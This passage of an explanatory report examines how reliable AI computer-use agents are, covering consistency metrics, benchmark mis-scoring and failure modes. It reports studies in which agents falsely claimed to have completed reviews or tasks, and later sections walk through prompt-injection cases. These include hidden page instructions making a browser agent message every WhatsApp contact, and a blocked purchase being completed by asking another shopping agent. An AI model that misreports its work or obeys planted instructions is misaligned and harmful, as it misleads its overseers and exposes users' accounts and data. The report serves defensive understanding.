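| pass@5 | 99.0% | 60% |

Agent A's pass^5 is 0.6^5, or about 8%, and its pass@5 is 1 − 0.4^5, or about 99%. Agent A is useful where failures are obvious and the task is easy to retry. Agent B suits unsupervised work better, because a company could give it all the hotel invoices and keep the taxi receipts for a person. The company could not safely leave any of the work to Agent A.

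The measure pass^k comes from τ-bench (tau-bench), a 2024 benchmark in which an agent handles refunds, bookings and cancellations for simulated customers. Consistency matters in customer service because thousands of people make the same request and each expects the right answer.

If attempts at a task are independent, an agent with an average success rate of p has a pass^k between p^k and p. Opus 4.8's 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified is therefore compatible with a pass^5 anywhere from 41% to 83.5%, and its 20.6% on OSWorld 2.0 with a pass^5 from 0.04% to 20.6%. In the METR data on GPT-5, about a third of the tasks gave mixed results, which suggests that real agents fall between these extremes.

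To find out where an agent falls, researchers have to repeat each task. If it succeeds c times in n attempts, the standard estimate of pass^k for that task is

C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. This is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain only successes. With four successes in five attempts, the estimate of pass^2 is 6/10, or 60%, and the estimate of pass^5 is zero.

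In a recent test on AA-AnalystAgent, a benchmark from the AI-comparison company Artificial Analysis, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly in all five attempts, a measure called pass^5. An agent with a 91% chance of answering each question correctly would have about the same pass^5, and so would one that always got 62.5% of the questions right and always got the rest wrong. A user could tell these two agents apart by also looking at their average scores, which would be 91% and 62.5%.

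### Reliability has risen less than accuracy

Repeating a task in identical conditions tests only one part of reliability. In offices, websites change, users phrase requests differently, and software fails. Rabanser, Narayanan and colleagues at Princeton University drew on fields such as aviation and nuclear power to divide reliability into four dimensions, measured by twelve metrics.

| Dimension | Metrics |
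|---|---|
| Consistency: does a repeat go the same way? | Outcome; mix of actions; order of actions; cost and other resources |
| Robustness: does performance hold up when conditions change? | Tool faults; changed data formats; reworded requests |
| Predictability: does the agent's confidence match its results? | Calibration; discrimination; Brier score |
| Safety: how bad are the failures? | Share of tasks without a violation; severity of violations |

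Outcome consistency is the average of (2p − 1)^2 across tasks, where p is the agent's success rate on each task. It equals 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Agent A would score 0.04 and Agent B would score 1. With only five runs per task, the measured value is somewhat too high. For example, an agent that succeeded at random half the time would average 0.2 instead of 0.

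Each robustness metric is the agent's accuracy under changed conditions divided by its normal accuracy, capped at 1. To measure predictability, the researchers asked agents to rate their confidence after each task. An agent is well calibrated if it succeeds on about 80% of the tasks where it reports 80% confidence. Discrimination is the chance that the agent was more confident about a randomly chosen success than about a randomly chosen failure. An agent that reports 80% confidence every time could be well calibrated and still discriminate poorly, so its user would know how many runs to distrust but not which ones. The Brier score, which uses the squared gap between confidence and outcome, reflects both properties.

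The overall score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety separate because an average would hide rare disasters. Their safety score is 1 minus the product of how often the agent breaks rules and how severe the violations are. An agent that behaves perfectly in 99% of tasks and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% would score 0.99.

The study tested 15 models, released from early 2024 to mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 research-style tasks that require web browsing, files and several steps of reasoning. The study also used 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, leaving out the other 24 because an earlier review had found errors in them. It ran each task five times and reworded each request five ways. It also made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed the names and formats of data.

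Over those two years, overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, while accuracy rose much more. Agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it again. They tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. They coped well with broken tools and changed formats, but many did worse when the researchers reworded a request, for example from "cancel my subscription" to "end my plan". Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task.

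The newest models in the study included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Recent models were better calibrated and broke fewer rules, and the latest were generally somewhat less sensitive to wording. But recent models did not reliably improve in outcome consistency across both benchmarks, and their discrimination on GAIA barely improved or got worse. On τ-bench, the most common violation for every model was a wrong charge or refund.

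Some of the gap between accuracy and reliability may come from how the researchers measured consistency. An agent whose success rate on a task rises from 10% to 50% becomes more useful, but its outcome consistency falls from 0.64 to 0. Consistency must rise again as success rates approach 100%, and an agent that succeeds 99% of the time on every task scores 0.96. So consistency will seem to stagnate while agents can do many tasks only some of the time. This doesn't explain why agents remain sensitive to wording or are poor at telling their successes from their failures.

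The temperature settings may also have favoured older models. Temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is, and Rabanser and colleagues set it to zero wherever they could. Reasoning models don't let users change it, so they ran at their defaults. If those defaults added randomness, the comparison understates how much consistency has improved.

The study used only one harness per benchmark, and AI judges identified the safety violations. Its agents worked through text-based tools, so the results apply only indirectly to agents that have to find buttons on a screen. It is still good evidence that accuracy alone is a poor measure of reliability, since models with much higher accuracy still varied from run to run.

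### When the scoring is wrong

Benchmark scores can also be wrong. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, re-examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures and judged 15.3% of those scores wrong (95% confidence interval 10.4–22.0%). In 10.7% of the runs, the agent had done the task but the scoring software rejected a valid result. In another 4.7%, the task was impossible as set. In one OSWorld task, for example, the agent was asked about the battery of a virtual machine that had no battery.

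Two AI models from different companies judged every run from its screenshots and recorded actions. Two groups of people then independently judged 104 of the runs, including every run the models had disagreed on, and the people did not always agree either. On those 104 runs, the share of verdicts judged wrong ranged from 7.7% for one AI model to 20.2% for one human group. The 15.3% is therefore a rough estimate.

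Dong and colleagues found that 10 of 57 failure verdicts (17.5%) for the original OSWorld were wrong, even though they took the runs from the corrected edition. If the same share of Opus 4.8's failures were wrongly judged, its true score would be about 86% instead of 83.5%.

The correction would matter more for a benchmark on which agents mostly fail. If 15.3% of Opus 4.8's recorded failures on OSWorld 2.0 were really successes, its full-completion rate would be about 33% instead of 20.6%, which would still leave about two in three workflows unfinished. This is only an illustration, because Dong and colleagues did not audit OSWorld 2.0, and XLANG Lab checked whether its own scoring rejected valid solutions.

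A benchmark can also pass an agent that did the task wrongly, and correcting those errors could lower the scores. Dong and colleagues looked only at failures, so they have no estimate of how often this happens. These errors are more dangerous for unsupervised work because they would make an agent look ready when it isn't.

### Is computer use solved?

Furze bases his claim that computer use is mostly solved on a few tasks of his own. Steelman Labs' *Computer use is far from solved* (2026) had argued the opposite two months earlier, citing two demanding benchmarks on which agents fully completed 20.6% of tasks (OSWorld 2.0) and 26.2% (Agents' Last Exam, which covers professional work). Those scores predate the models Furze used.

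Both claims can be true, because an agent can handle a consultant's everyday jobs and still fail most workflows that take a professional an hour or more. Neither side reports how often an agent succeeds when it repeats the same task, which someone would need to know before letting it work unsupervised.

Steelman Labs's second objection is that agents do much of their work by avoiding the interface. In one OSWorld 2.0 task, GPT-5.5 was supposed to book a hotel suite on a website. It read the site's code, found the internal address that receives bookings and sent the reservation there directly. Steelman Labs also points to WebGames, a set of simple tasks that require quick reactions and precise mouse control. People succeed on more than 95% of them. Steelman Labs says models lag far behind but doesn't give their scores. The company is developing a separate component for clicking and other manipulation,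 so it has a commercial interest in this criticism.

The claim that agents bypassed the graphical interface in most tasks fits GPT-5.5 better than Opus 4.7. According to *OSWorld 2.0*, GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, direct requests and file operations, while Opus 4.7 split its effort about equally between these and the graphical interface.

Whether bypassing the interface counts as a failure depends on what the user wants. Su would call it computer use, and a traveller may not care how the agent booked the suite. But a direct request might skip the page that shows the cancellation terms, and some instructions appear only on the screen. XLANG Lab found that GPT-5.5 did well on tasks with structured interfaces but worse when it had to work through the visible pages to discover a constraint.

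## Why do agents fail on long tasks, and do they notice?

Agents usually fail because they follow a bad plan or don't notice that an action had no effect. Misplaced clicks cause fewer failures. Agents often report unfinished work as finished, so a user who reads only the final message can miss the failure.

### Why an agent succeeds once and then fails

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues gave an agent based on GPT-5 ten attempts at each OSWorld task. It succeeded at least once on about 78% of the tasks, but all ten times on only about 36%. To find out why, they varied the randomness of the run, the clarity of the instructions and the agent's plan. In these experiments, agents attempted each task three times, and a task counted as reliably solved only if all three attempts succeeded.

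An average can hide tasks that got worse, so the researchers compared each task's results with and without a change. If the change makes b tasks reliable and c tasks unreliable, the net gain is b − c. To check whether the difference could be due to chance, McNemar's test divides (b − c)² by b + c. For example, 60 gains and 12 losses give a net gain of 48 and a test value of 32, far above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level.

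The table shows the share of tasks that each agent solved three times out of three.

| Setting | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 45.4% | 61.2% | 35.7% |
| Cosmetic changes to the environment | 41.6% | 55.7% | 35.5% |
| Clarified instructions | 57.6% | 67.3% | 38.2% |
| Clarified instructions and a refined plan | 65.1% | 66.2% | 42.4% |
| Up to five retries, told only that the run failed | 55.7% | 66.8% | 49.6% |
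| Up to five retries, told what was wrong | 63.2% | 70.6% | 63.4% |

Randomness in word choice explains only part of why agents succeed on some attempts at a task and fail on others. When the researchers removed it from three smaller open models, two gained about 20 tasks each that they could complete reliably, and the third lost 20. All three were still inconsistent. Claude lost a net 20 tasks after cosmetic changes that didn't affect what it had to do. GPT-5 lost ten, which could be chance.

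Clearer instructions helped more, with a net gain of 48 tasks for GPT-5 and 22 for Claude. Kimi's gain of nine was not significant on this test, though its total number of successful runs rose significantly. The researchers could see the scoring script when they wrote the clarifications, while a user often doesn't know in advance which detail the agent will misread, so the gains are probably larger than an ordinary user could achieve.

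Better plans had mixed effects. Making an agent reuse a plan it had written before its first attempt helped little. The researchers then drew plans from earlier runs, using the true results to tell good runs from bad, and refined the plans once. GPT-5 gained another 27 reliable tasks, but Claude lost 15 after the first round and recovered most of them after the second. The researchers suspect that Claude's preference for code caused the loss, because the program reviewing its runs had trouble detecting changes that didn't appear on the screen.

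### Where runs go wrong

In their audit, Dong and colleagues classified the 122 failures that were the agent's fault, looking for the earliest error that caused each run to fail.

| Type of error | Share of failures | Most common form |
|---|---|---|
| Verification and feedback | 39.3% | Repeating an action that has no effect (29.5%) |
| Planning | 35.2% | Going round in circles without finding another plan (16.4%) |
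| Execution | 13.9% | Choosing the wrong button or position (7.4%) |
| Other or unclear | 11.5% | |

In one run, an agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page kept showing "No Results". The clicks landed where the agent intended, but it didn't notice that nothing had changed.

The exact shares are uncertain because the two AI models that classified the failures agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.41, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement). Most of the tasks were also short, but XLANG Lab's diagnosis of the much longer OSWorld 2.0 workflows supports the same conclusion.

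Clicking is still a serious problem for weaker models. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) divided 305 tasks into 2,814 subgoals, most of which an agent can attempt only after completing earlier ones. The researchers used human labels for each step of a set of sample runs to choose an AI judge, which then scored 14 models. Only 39.0% of MiniMax M3's clicks advanced the task, compared with 92.5% for Claude Opus 4.8. In one run, M3 tried to close a window and missed the X button. Opus 4.8 had more trouble with dragging and moving the pointer, where 74.3% of its actions advanced the task.

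Opus 4.8 had the best overall result in September 2026, completing every feasible subgoal in 77.7% of tasks. Claude Opus 5 did so in 75.7% of tasks and completed 85.6% of all feasible subgoals. Tasks had an average of 9.2 subgoals, so Opus 5 would have finished only about 24% of them if it had missed subgoals independently. Instead, its misses were concentrated in a minority of runs, as expected if missing one subgoal blocks the rest.

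Some subgoals were impossible, such as choosing a menu option that didn't exist. Claude Sonnet 5 spent an average of 39.8 steps on each impossible subgoal it attempted, and Opus 5 spent 9.5. Yet Opus 5 once spent 59 steps on actions unrelated to the goal.

Agents can also lose track of what they have done. Khanal and colleagues describe "meltdowns", in which an agent repeats the same calls, contradicts what it saw earlier or invents a tool's output. An agent in a meltdown may also switch between reading, writing and searching without a coherent strategy. They detected meltdowns by looking for a sudden rise in disorder across five consecutive tool calls, and found them in up to 19% of a model's runs. This method would miss an agent that keeps making one identical call, because identical calls show no disorder. Adding a memory didn't improve long-task scores for any of the ten open models,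 and made some worse.

Agents can also fail when something changes partway through a job. *EgoUseBench* (2026) tests agents while the user's situation changes. In 149 of the 1,019 runs that included an update (14.6%), the agent achieved the original goal but not the revised one. Similarly, an agent filing an expense claim might charge the hotel to the original project even though the employee asked halfway through to charge it to a different one.

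An agent can also take the right kind of information from the wrong place, such as the hotel total from last year's report instead of this year's invoice. Long office tasks give it many chances to make this mistake, since most tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* require it to carry information between applications. Neither Dong and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues count these mix-ups separately, so it is unclear how often they happen.

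### Why an unnoticed failure is worse

When an agent fails and reports the failure, someone can finish the job by hand, but if it reports success instead, the error remains until somebody finds it or it does damage.

Suppose two agents each process a hundred expense claims. Agent A fails on ten and reports them all, and each takes $10 of an employee's time to fix. Agent B fails on three and reports none, and each costs $200 in losses plus the same $10 to fix. Agent A's failures cost $100 in total and Agent B's cost $630, even though Agent B has the higher success rate.

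Honest reporting therefore lowers the success rate that unsupervised work requires. With a $5 check that catches every error and a $200 loss from each uncaught one, the earlier formula gave a required success rate of 97.5%. If the agent reported 80% of its failures and never reported a success as a failure, the employee could stop checking the tasks it reported as successful once its overall success rate reached about 89%.

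Unnoticed errors can also spread within a task. In Wu and colleagues' receipt-entry tasks, an entry in the wrong field can displace a later entry, and one wrong amount makes the summary wrong too.

### How often agents report success falsely

On GAIA, Rabanser and colleagues found little or no improvement in how well agents' stated confidence separates successes from failures.

Web agents can also declare a task finished when it has failed. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) reports tests on websites altered to make tasks harder. Four of six text-based agents declared 99–100% of their runs finished, but 54–85% of those runs had failed. Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 declared only about 65% finished, but 55% and 58% of those had failed. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a product return, received a forged success message and stopped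 without checking the order's status. Failure rates would be lower on ordinary websites, but success messages can be wrong there too.

False reports are also common when nobody has tampered with the task. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review sets of files, such as a software team's backlog or the code of a payments service. Each set was small enough to fit in every model's memory. The researchers counted a file as read if the agent had received at least one line found only in that file, then compared the list of files read with the agent's final report.

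Agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of these incomplete runs, the agent falsely claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap. Together, these misleading reports made up 80.4% of incomplete runs, ranging from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Of all the runs in which the agent gave no warning of a gap, at least 63% had one.

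Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files, and agents that did not open every file missed more of them. Agents that opened every file missed 32.4% of the defects, those that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2%, and those that admitted a gap missed 76.8%, though users of this last group knew that the review was incomplete.

The researchers tested coding agents and made the reviews demanding because simpler ones didn't reliably produce false claims, so the rates can't be applied to expense claims. But the results show that an agent's final report is weak evidence that it did the work.

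*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (November 2026) classifies the false claims in coding agents' work reports. Of these false claims, 69.3% overstated success. In one case, an agent announced "All tasks complete" after two tests passed, although its code still skipped some of the database indexes the user had asked for. An office agent would make a similar mistake if it saw "form saved" and reported that it had submitted the form.

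Training may encourage this behaviour, because a model can get rewarded for claiming completion if the grader favours a convincing report and doesn't check the work. Smyth and colleagues did not test this explanation, but they note that OpenAI blamed such grading for false claims by its o3 model. OpenAI responded by rewarding models for admitting failure on impossible tasks. The later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete runs.

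### Asking the user

Clarification can reduce errors caused by an ambiguous request. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues simulated a user who reviewed a failed run and explained how it differed from what the task required. With up to five retries, this raised the share of tasks that GPT-5 solved three times out of three from 45.4% to 63.2%, and Kimi's from 35.7% to 63.4%. Claude's share rose less, from 61.2% to 70.6%.

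The simulated user had access to the scoring results, so it always knew when the agent had failed. A real user would first have to discover the failure, and in some failed attempts the agent would already have sent an email or made a payment.

Asking before acting avoids that damage but takes time. If an employee needs ninety seconds to answer each question, one question on each of twenty expense claims takes half an hour. Asking helps only if the agent recognises that the request is ambiguous.

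### Using a separate checker

A second model can check whether the agent has finished. It needs the screenshots, the actions or the resulting files, because the agent's own report may be false. In the product-return example, a useful checker would open the order page instead of relying on the success message.

The best judge that Wang and colleagues tested, GPT-5.6 Sol, agreed with the human labels 94.1% of the time on whether an agent had completed a subgoal, compared with 95.6% for an independent human reviewer. The judge cost about 82 cents per task, while Opus 4.8 cost $5.60 in model fees to carry one out. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna agreed with the labels 91.2% of the time and cost about five cents per task.

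These figures don't give q, the share of failures that a check catches. If agents had completed 90% of the subgoals, a judge that always answered "complete" would be right 90% of the time but catch no failures. Sol also underestimated how often agents attempted something impossible, putting it at 5.1% of steps, while people put it at 15.3%.

Repetition is easier to catch. The largest category in Dong and colleagues' audit was agents repeating an action while the screen stayed the same. They suggest that a simple program could flag this. It would need no model and very little computing power. They haven't tested the idea, and a slow-loading page could cause a false alarm.

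### Trying several times and voting

Running an agent several times on the same task helps if someone can identify a successful attempt. The GPT-5 agent that solved about 78% of tasks at least once in ten attempts could reach that success rate if a selector always picked a successful attempt when there was one, but at ten times the cost. The attempts would also have to run on separate copies of the software, or the agent might submit the same expense claim ten times.

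Voting selects an answer without a judge. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applies voting to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves.

Each call to the model, GPT-4.1 mini, chose a single move. The model received the strategy, the previous move and the current position of every disk, and returned its move and the new position. The system discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, since these often came from confused reasoning. It repeated the request until one answer had come up three more times than any other, then passed the new position to the next call. The system completed the puzzle without an error.

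Suppose each answer is right with probability p, and all the wrong answers agree with one another, which is the worst case. The right answer gets k votes ahead first with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k).

If p is 99%, a model without voting has about a 37% chance of getting through 100 moves. Requiring a three-vote lead gives it about a 34% chance of getting through all 1,048,575 moves, and requiring a four-vote lead raises that to about 99%. Each move then takes at least as many model calls as the required lead.

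Voting works here because random errors rarely fall on the same move. In a trial on 10,000 moves, two independent runs never made an error on the same one. But if most attempts share a misunderstanding, voting makes the wrong result more likely. Suppose an employee has made two trips to Lisbon, and the agent picks the wrong one 80% of the time. Voting until one trip leads by three votes would select the wrong trip 98.5% of the time, and requiring a larger lead would make this worse. Asking the employee which trip is the right one could settle it.

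Office work also lacks some of the features that made the puzzle suitable. For the puzzle, Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy, and a few numbers described the whole position. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) shows mathematically that in a million-step task, the chance of a wrong vote and the loss of information between steps must both be around one in a million or lower at each step. An expense claim takes far fewer steps, but its state is harder to hand over in full because it is spread across a mailbox, a form and a bank account. When Wu and colleagues gave each receipt to a fresh copy of an agent, without voting, accuracy fell.

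### Replacing clicks with code

An agent can avoid many of the steps at which it might fail by using code instead of clicking. If an agent makes an unrecovered error once in 200 clicks, it completes a 40-click form about 82% of the time. If a single command could do the same job and worked 99% of the time, the agent would fail far less often. These figures are illustrative, since none of the studies above isolates the gain from switching to code.

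The gain from using code may be modest for the leading models, which already click accurately. In Dong and colleagues' audit, execution errors made up only 13.9% of failures, though code might also prevent some failures in which an agent keeps clicking with no effect. An agent that has chosen the wrong trip would still file the wrong claim, and code would let it do so faster.

Fixed programs also break when their environment changes. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues suggest using a program to guide the work and a model to adapt it when, for example, a form gains a new field. Any checker would then have to inspect the files and records the code changed, since screenshots may not show those changes.

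## How can a web page or a file take control of an agent?

A language model receives its user's request and whatever it is reading as a single input, and nothing in that input reliably marks which words the model should obey. Anyone who can put text where an agent will read it can therefore try to give the agent orders. This attack is called prompt injection, and it doesn't require the user's password or access to the computer.

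### One stream of text

In the expense claim example, the harness passes the model the employee's request, the latest screenshot, the vendor's standing instructions and a record of the run so far. The model processes all this as one sequence and predicts what comes next. If the hotel's invoice contains a sentence addressed to the agent, that sentence joins the same sequence as the employee's request.

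The harness can label the invoice as outside material, and developers can train the model to ignore instructions in material with that label. But the label is just more input, and training only makes the model more likely to ignore those instructions, so a cleverly worded invoice may still get the model to follow them.

Databases had a similar problem, and programmers know how to solve it. Many databases take commands in a language called SQL. In an SQL injection, an attacker types code into, say, the surname box on a website. If the website pastes the contents of the box into a command, the database runs the attacker's code. The solution is a parameterised query, in which the website sends the command and the surname separately, so the database never treats the surname as code.

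David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (December 2025) that language models do not separate instructions from data. A model only predicts the next token (a word or part of a word), so he thinks developers may never be able to rule out prompt injection as they can SQL injection. In his example, a recruiter uses a model to score CVs. A candidate can hide a line in a CV that asks for approval, and the model may act on it as if the recruiter had written it.

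He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into using privileges the outsider lacks. Developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he advises those who build on language models to assume that some attacks will succeed and to limit the damage. The worst case is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. If a company can't accept the remaining risk, the job may not suit a language model. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, agrees that a company can't solve this problem once and move on.

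An agent can't ignore every instruction it reads. One OSWorld 2.0 workflow, for example, requires it to follow a PDF guide to filing expenses. A useful agent follows that guide but ignores an instruction in an invoice to forward the mailbox. Both the guide and the invoice are outside material, so even a perfect label for such material wouldn't settle which instructions to follow.

Vulnerability to these attacks doesn't prove that agents are unfit to work alone, because companies give accounts to people even though people fall for fraudulent emails. David Kohlbrenner, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, says the attacks on agents are to some extent the same ones that work on people, but that agents still fall for some that people wouldn't.

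### What an attacker needs

An attacker can steal data through an agent only if the agent has access to private data, reads content that an untrusted person can influence, and can act or send data out. Removing any one of these conditions blocks the theft. An agent that browses the web without access to the user's accounts or files has little to leak, and one that reads only documents the company wrote gives an outsider nowhere to put instructions.

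An agent that files expenses has all three. Access to the mailbox gives it two, because the mailbox holds private messages and anyone can send something to it. The agent can also submit forms and perhaps send email, so it can pass the private messages on.

Some other harms need only untrusted content and the ability to act. An agent can delete files or buy something for an attacker without revealing any private data. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) reports that the security firm Forcepoint therefore considers a browser AI low-risk if it can only summarise, but a high-impact target if it can send emails, run commands or make payments.

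Computer use tends to bring all three ingredients together. NVIDIA's *From Assistant to Adversary* points out that such an agent can act with the same access and permissions as the signed-in user. A company that connects an agent to its expense system through an API can limit it to a single permission, such as creating draft claims, but an agent in the employee's own browser may be able to reach every account the employee is logged in to.

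### The wall between websites

Browsers have long protected those accounts with the same-origin policy, which prevents one origin (roughly, one website) from reading or changing the content of another, even if the user has both open. For example, a malicious page in one tab can't read the bank balance in another. The policy also applies to frames, areas of a page that show content from somewhere else, as many advertisements do.

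Despite this policy, a person can copy information, such as an account number, from one tab to another. An agent that operates the browser for that person may be able to do the same, so an attacker who controls the agent can get around the policy without breaking it.

*Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (2026) reports tests of how seven browsers with built-in or added agents handle this. Roesner and Kohlbrenner ran the tests in late January and early February 2026 and presented the results that April. They put harmless statements, such as which animals a fictional Alice likes, on pages at two separate domains, then questioned each agent to find out what it could read. They also asked each agent to type into a page and to follow the page's instructions. ChatGPT Atlas appears twice in the table because they tested it with and without its agent mode.

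| Browser agent | Reads frames from another website | Types text when the user asks | Typed text when the page instructed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, agent mode | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | Yes | No |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | Yes | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | Yes, except passwords | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas, standard mode | No | With permission | With permission |
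| Edge with Copilot | No | No | No |
| Brave Leo AI | No | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No |

Every agent could see pages as the logged-in user sees them, though in Atlas's agent mode the user had to turn this on. Atlas in agent mode, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet could also read across websites and enter text, so an attacker whose injection succeeded could use any of them to get around the same-origin policy. Edge's agent freely read tabs from different websites but didn't type anything into a page, so it had no obvious way to send out what it read.

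The researchers carried out the complete theft only on Atlas. In one version, a malicious page took content from a frame showing another website. In the other, a frame took content from the page around it, which they consider more worrying because the frame could be an advertisement. Many ordinary pages carry advertisements, while sensitive websites such as banks often block other sites from displaying them in a frame.

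The study is better evidence about the wall than about how well the agents resist attack. In the basic test, the user asked the agent to follow the page's instructions, which is easier for an attacker than overriding an unrelated request. OpenAI declined the researchers' report because it didn't contain an end-to-end injection. The agents in Chrome, Claude for Chrome and Comet refused the page's instructions, but the researchers hadn't tried to write a sophisticated attack, so the refusals don't show that those agents are safe. Gifts from Microsoft, which makes Edge, paid for part of the work. All the products may have changed since February.

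The tests also found risks other than theft across frames. Atlas in agent mode and Claude for Chrome could read a password that the screen showed only as dots. Claude for Chrome could run its own code inside any page. Atlas, Gemini and Comet carried information from earlier websites into later answers, which requires no injection. A fake bank page could supply a false phone number, and the agent might repeat it weeks later when the user asks how to reach the bank.

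Other researchers reached a similar conclusion. The security company Trail of Bits demonstrated data theft in unnamed agentic browsers, and its *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends extending the same-origin policy to agents. Roesner and Kohlbrenner want browser makers to isolate agents by website and track where each piece of information came from. Their paper recommends that users avoid agentic browsers until that happens.

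### Demonstrations against real accounts

The security firm Zenity went further than the Washington study by hiding its instructions from the user and aiming them at real services. At the Black Hat conference in August 2026, its researchers described asking Atlas to sign up for a newsletter. Hidden instructions on the sign-up page led Atlas to use the logged-in WhatsApp account to message every contact. The message invited them to sign up too, so the attack could spread to any contact who gave the link to a similar agent.

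Gulf News' *WhatsApp warning* describes a second experiment, in which Atlas put a tablet in the basket of a signed-in Amazon account. OpenAI's safeguards stopped it from completing the purchase. The researchers then had Atlas ask Amazon's shopping assistant to finish the order, and the assistant did so without any injection. Blocking an agent from making payments is therefore not enough if it can ask another agent to pay.

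Zenity found more than 20 problems across products from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Perplexity, and judged Atlas the best protected of the tools it tested. Zenity works in security and has a commercial interest in such findings. It reported its findings to OpenAI in January, and OpenAI says it has strengthened Atlas since, so the current version may not behave as it did in the demonstration.

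Some takeovers exploit ordinary software errors rather than the model's inability to tell who is giving it instructions. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes a finding by Manifold Security that another browser extension could forge a user's click and make Claude for Chrome read Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar. Claude for Chrome didn't check whether the click was real, and a developer can add that check.

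In October 2026 another firm, Forever Security, reported flaws in the browsers inside five coding assistants. In all five, a web page or local file got past a protection that normal browsers have. Cursor and GitHub Copilot received fixes, but Codex and VS Code had none as of 29 October, according to Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex*. Microsoft and Anthropic declined Forever's reports because the developer must first choose to trust the project folder. Forever's researcher replied that the assistants are unusable without that trust, so everyone grants it.

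### Planted instructions on the live web

Many websites already contain instructions for AI systems. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* reports that Google searched for them in a public archive that collects 2–3 billion pages a month. Google says false positives, many from research papers and articles about prompt injection, overwhelmed its early searches. Most of the real instructions seemed to be experiments or pranks by individual website owners. A few were meant to delete the files on a visitor's computer, but Google thought such simple attempts were unlikely to succeed.

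The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. This figure measures attempts and doesn't show that any agent obeyed. The scan left out social media, and an archive of public pages can't contain private emails or shared documents, where an attacker could target one particular person.

Forcepoint found more purposeful attempts in its own search, including a page with the full details of a PayPal transaction, aimed at agents that can make payments. Several websites shared the same templates, which Forcepoint took as a sign of organised tools. Neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign. In July, the security firm Zscaler reported websites with hidden text meant to steer agents into cryptocurrency payments, according to *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026). Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks,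 reported the first attempt it had observed to get an advertisement past an AI reviewer. These are security vendors' own observations, and a planted instruction is only an attempted attack.

### From attempts to infected machines

An experiment with harmless code gives better evidence that agents act on outside text in real companies. Researchers at an Israeli startup searched 6,214 websites of defence contractors, large corporations and technology companies for files that help AI systems read a site. Schneier on Security's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (2026) reports that on 120 of the sites, these files pointed to software packages or web addresses that nobody had registered. The researchers registered a few of the names and put up packages that only contacted their own server.

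A machine at a Fortune 500 company made contact within an hour, and a few dozen more followed. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* identifies the agents involved. The websites' owners meant no harm, and the agents were following ordinary but faulty documentation. A criminal who registered the same names first could have supplied malware.

Some files are meant to give agents instructions. For example, developers put a text file called AGENTS.md in a project folder to tell coding agents which tools to use and how to test their work. Agents are supposed to follow this file, so it is dangerous if an attacker wrote it.

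According to Mynavi News' *CodexとClaude Codeに攻撃の恐れ、悪意ある指示ファイルで不正コード実行* (2026), Forever Security reported on 22 October 2026 that it had found a malicious AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder of a customer's computer. The customer's coding agent had read the file and was trying to install a malicious package when Forever's monitoring software stopped it. The package belonged to a criminal campaign that had gone unnoticed for about two years.

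Nobody knows how the attacker got the file into the Downloads folder. TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* reports that Forever's researchers assume a website put it there, since browsers can save a file to Downloads without a click. The news site BleepingComputer confirmed that a page could save a harmless file this way, according to Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier*. Operating systems ask for approval before they run a downloaded program, but a text file doesn't trigger that protection.

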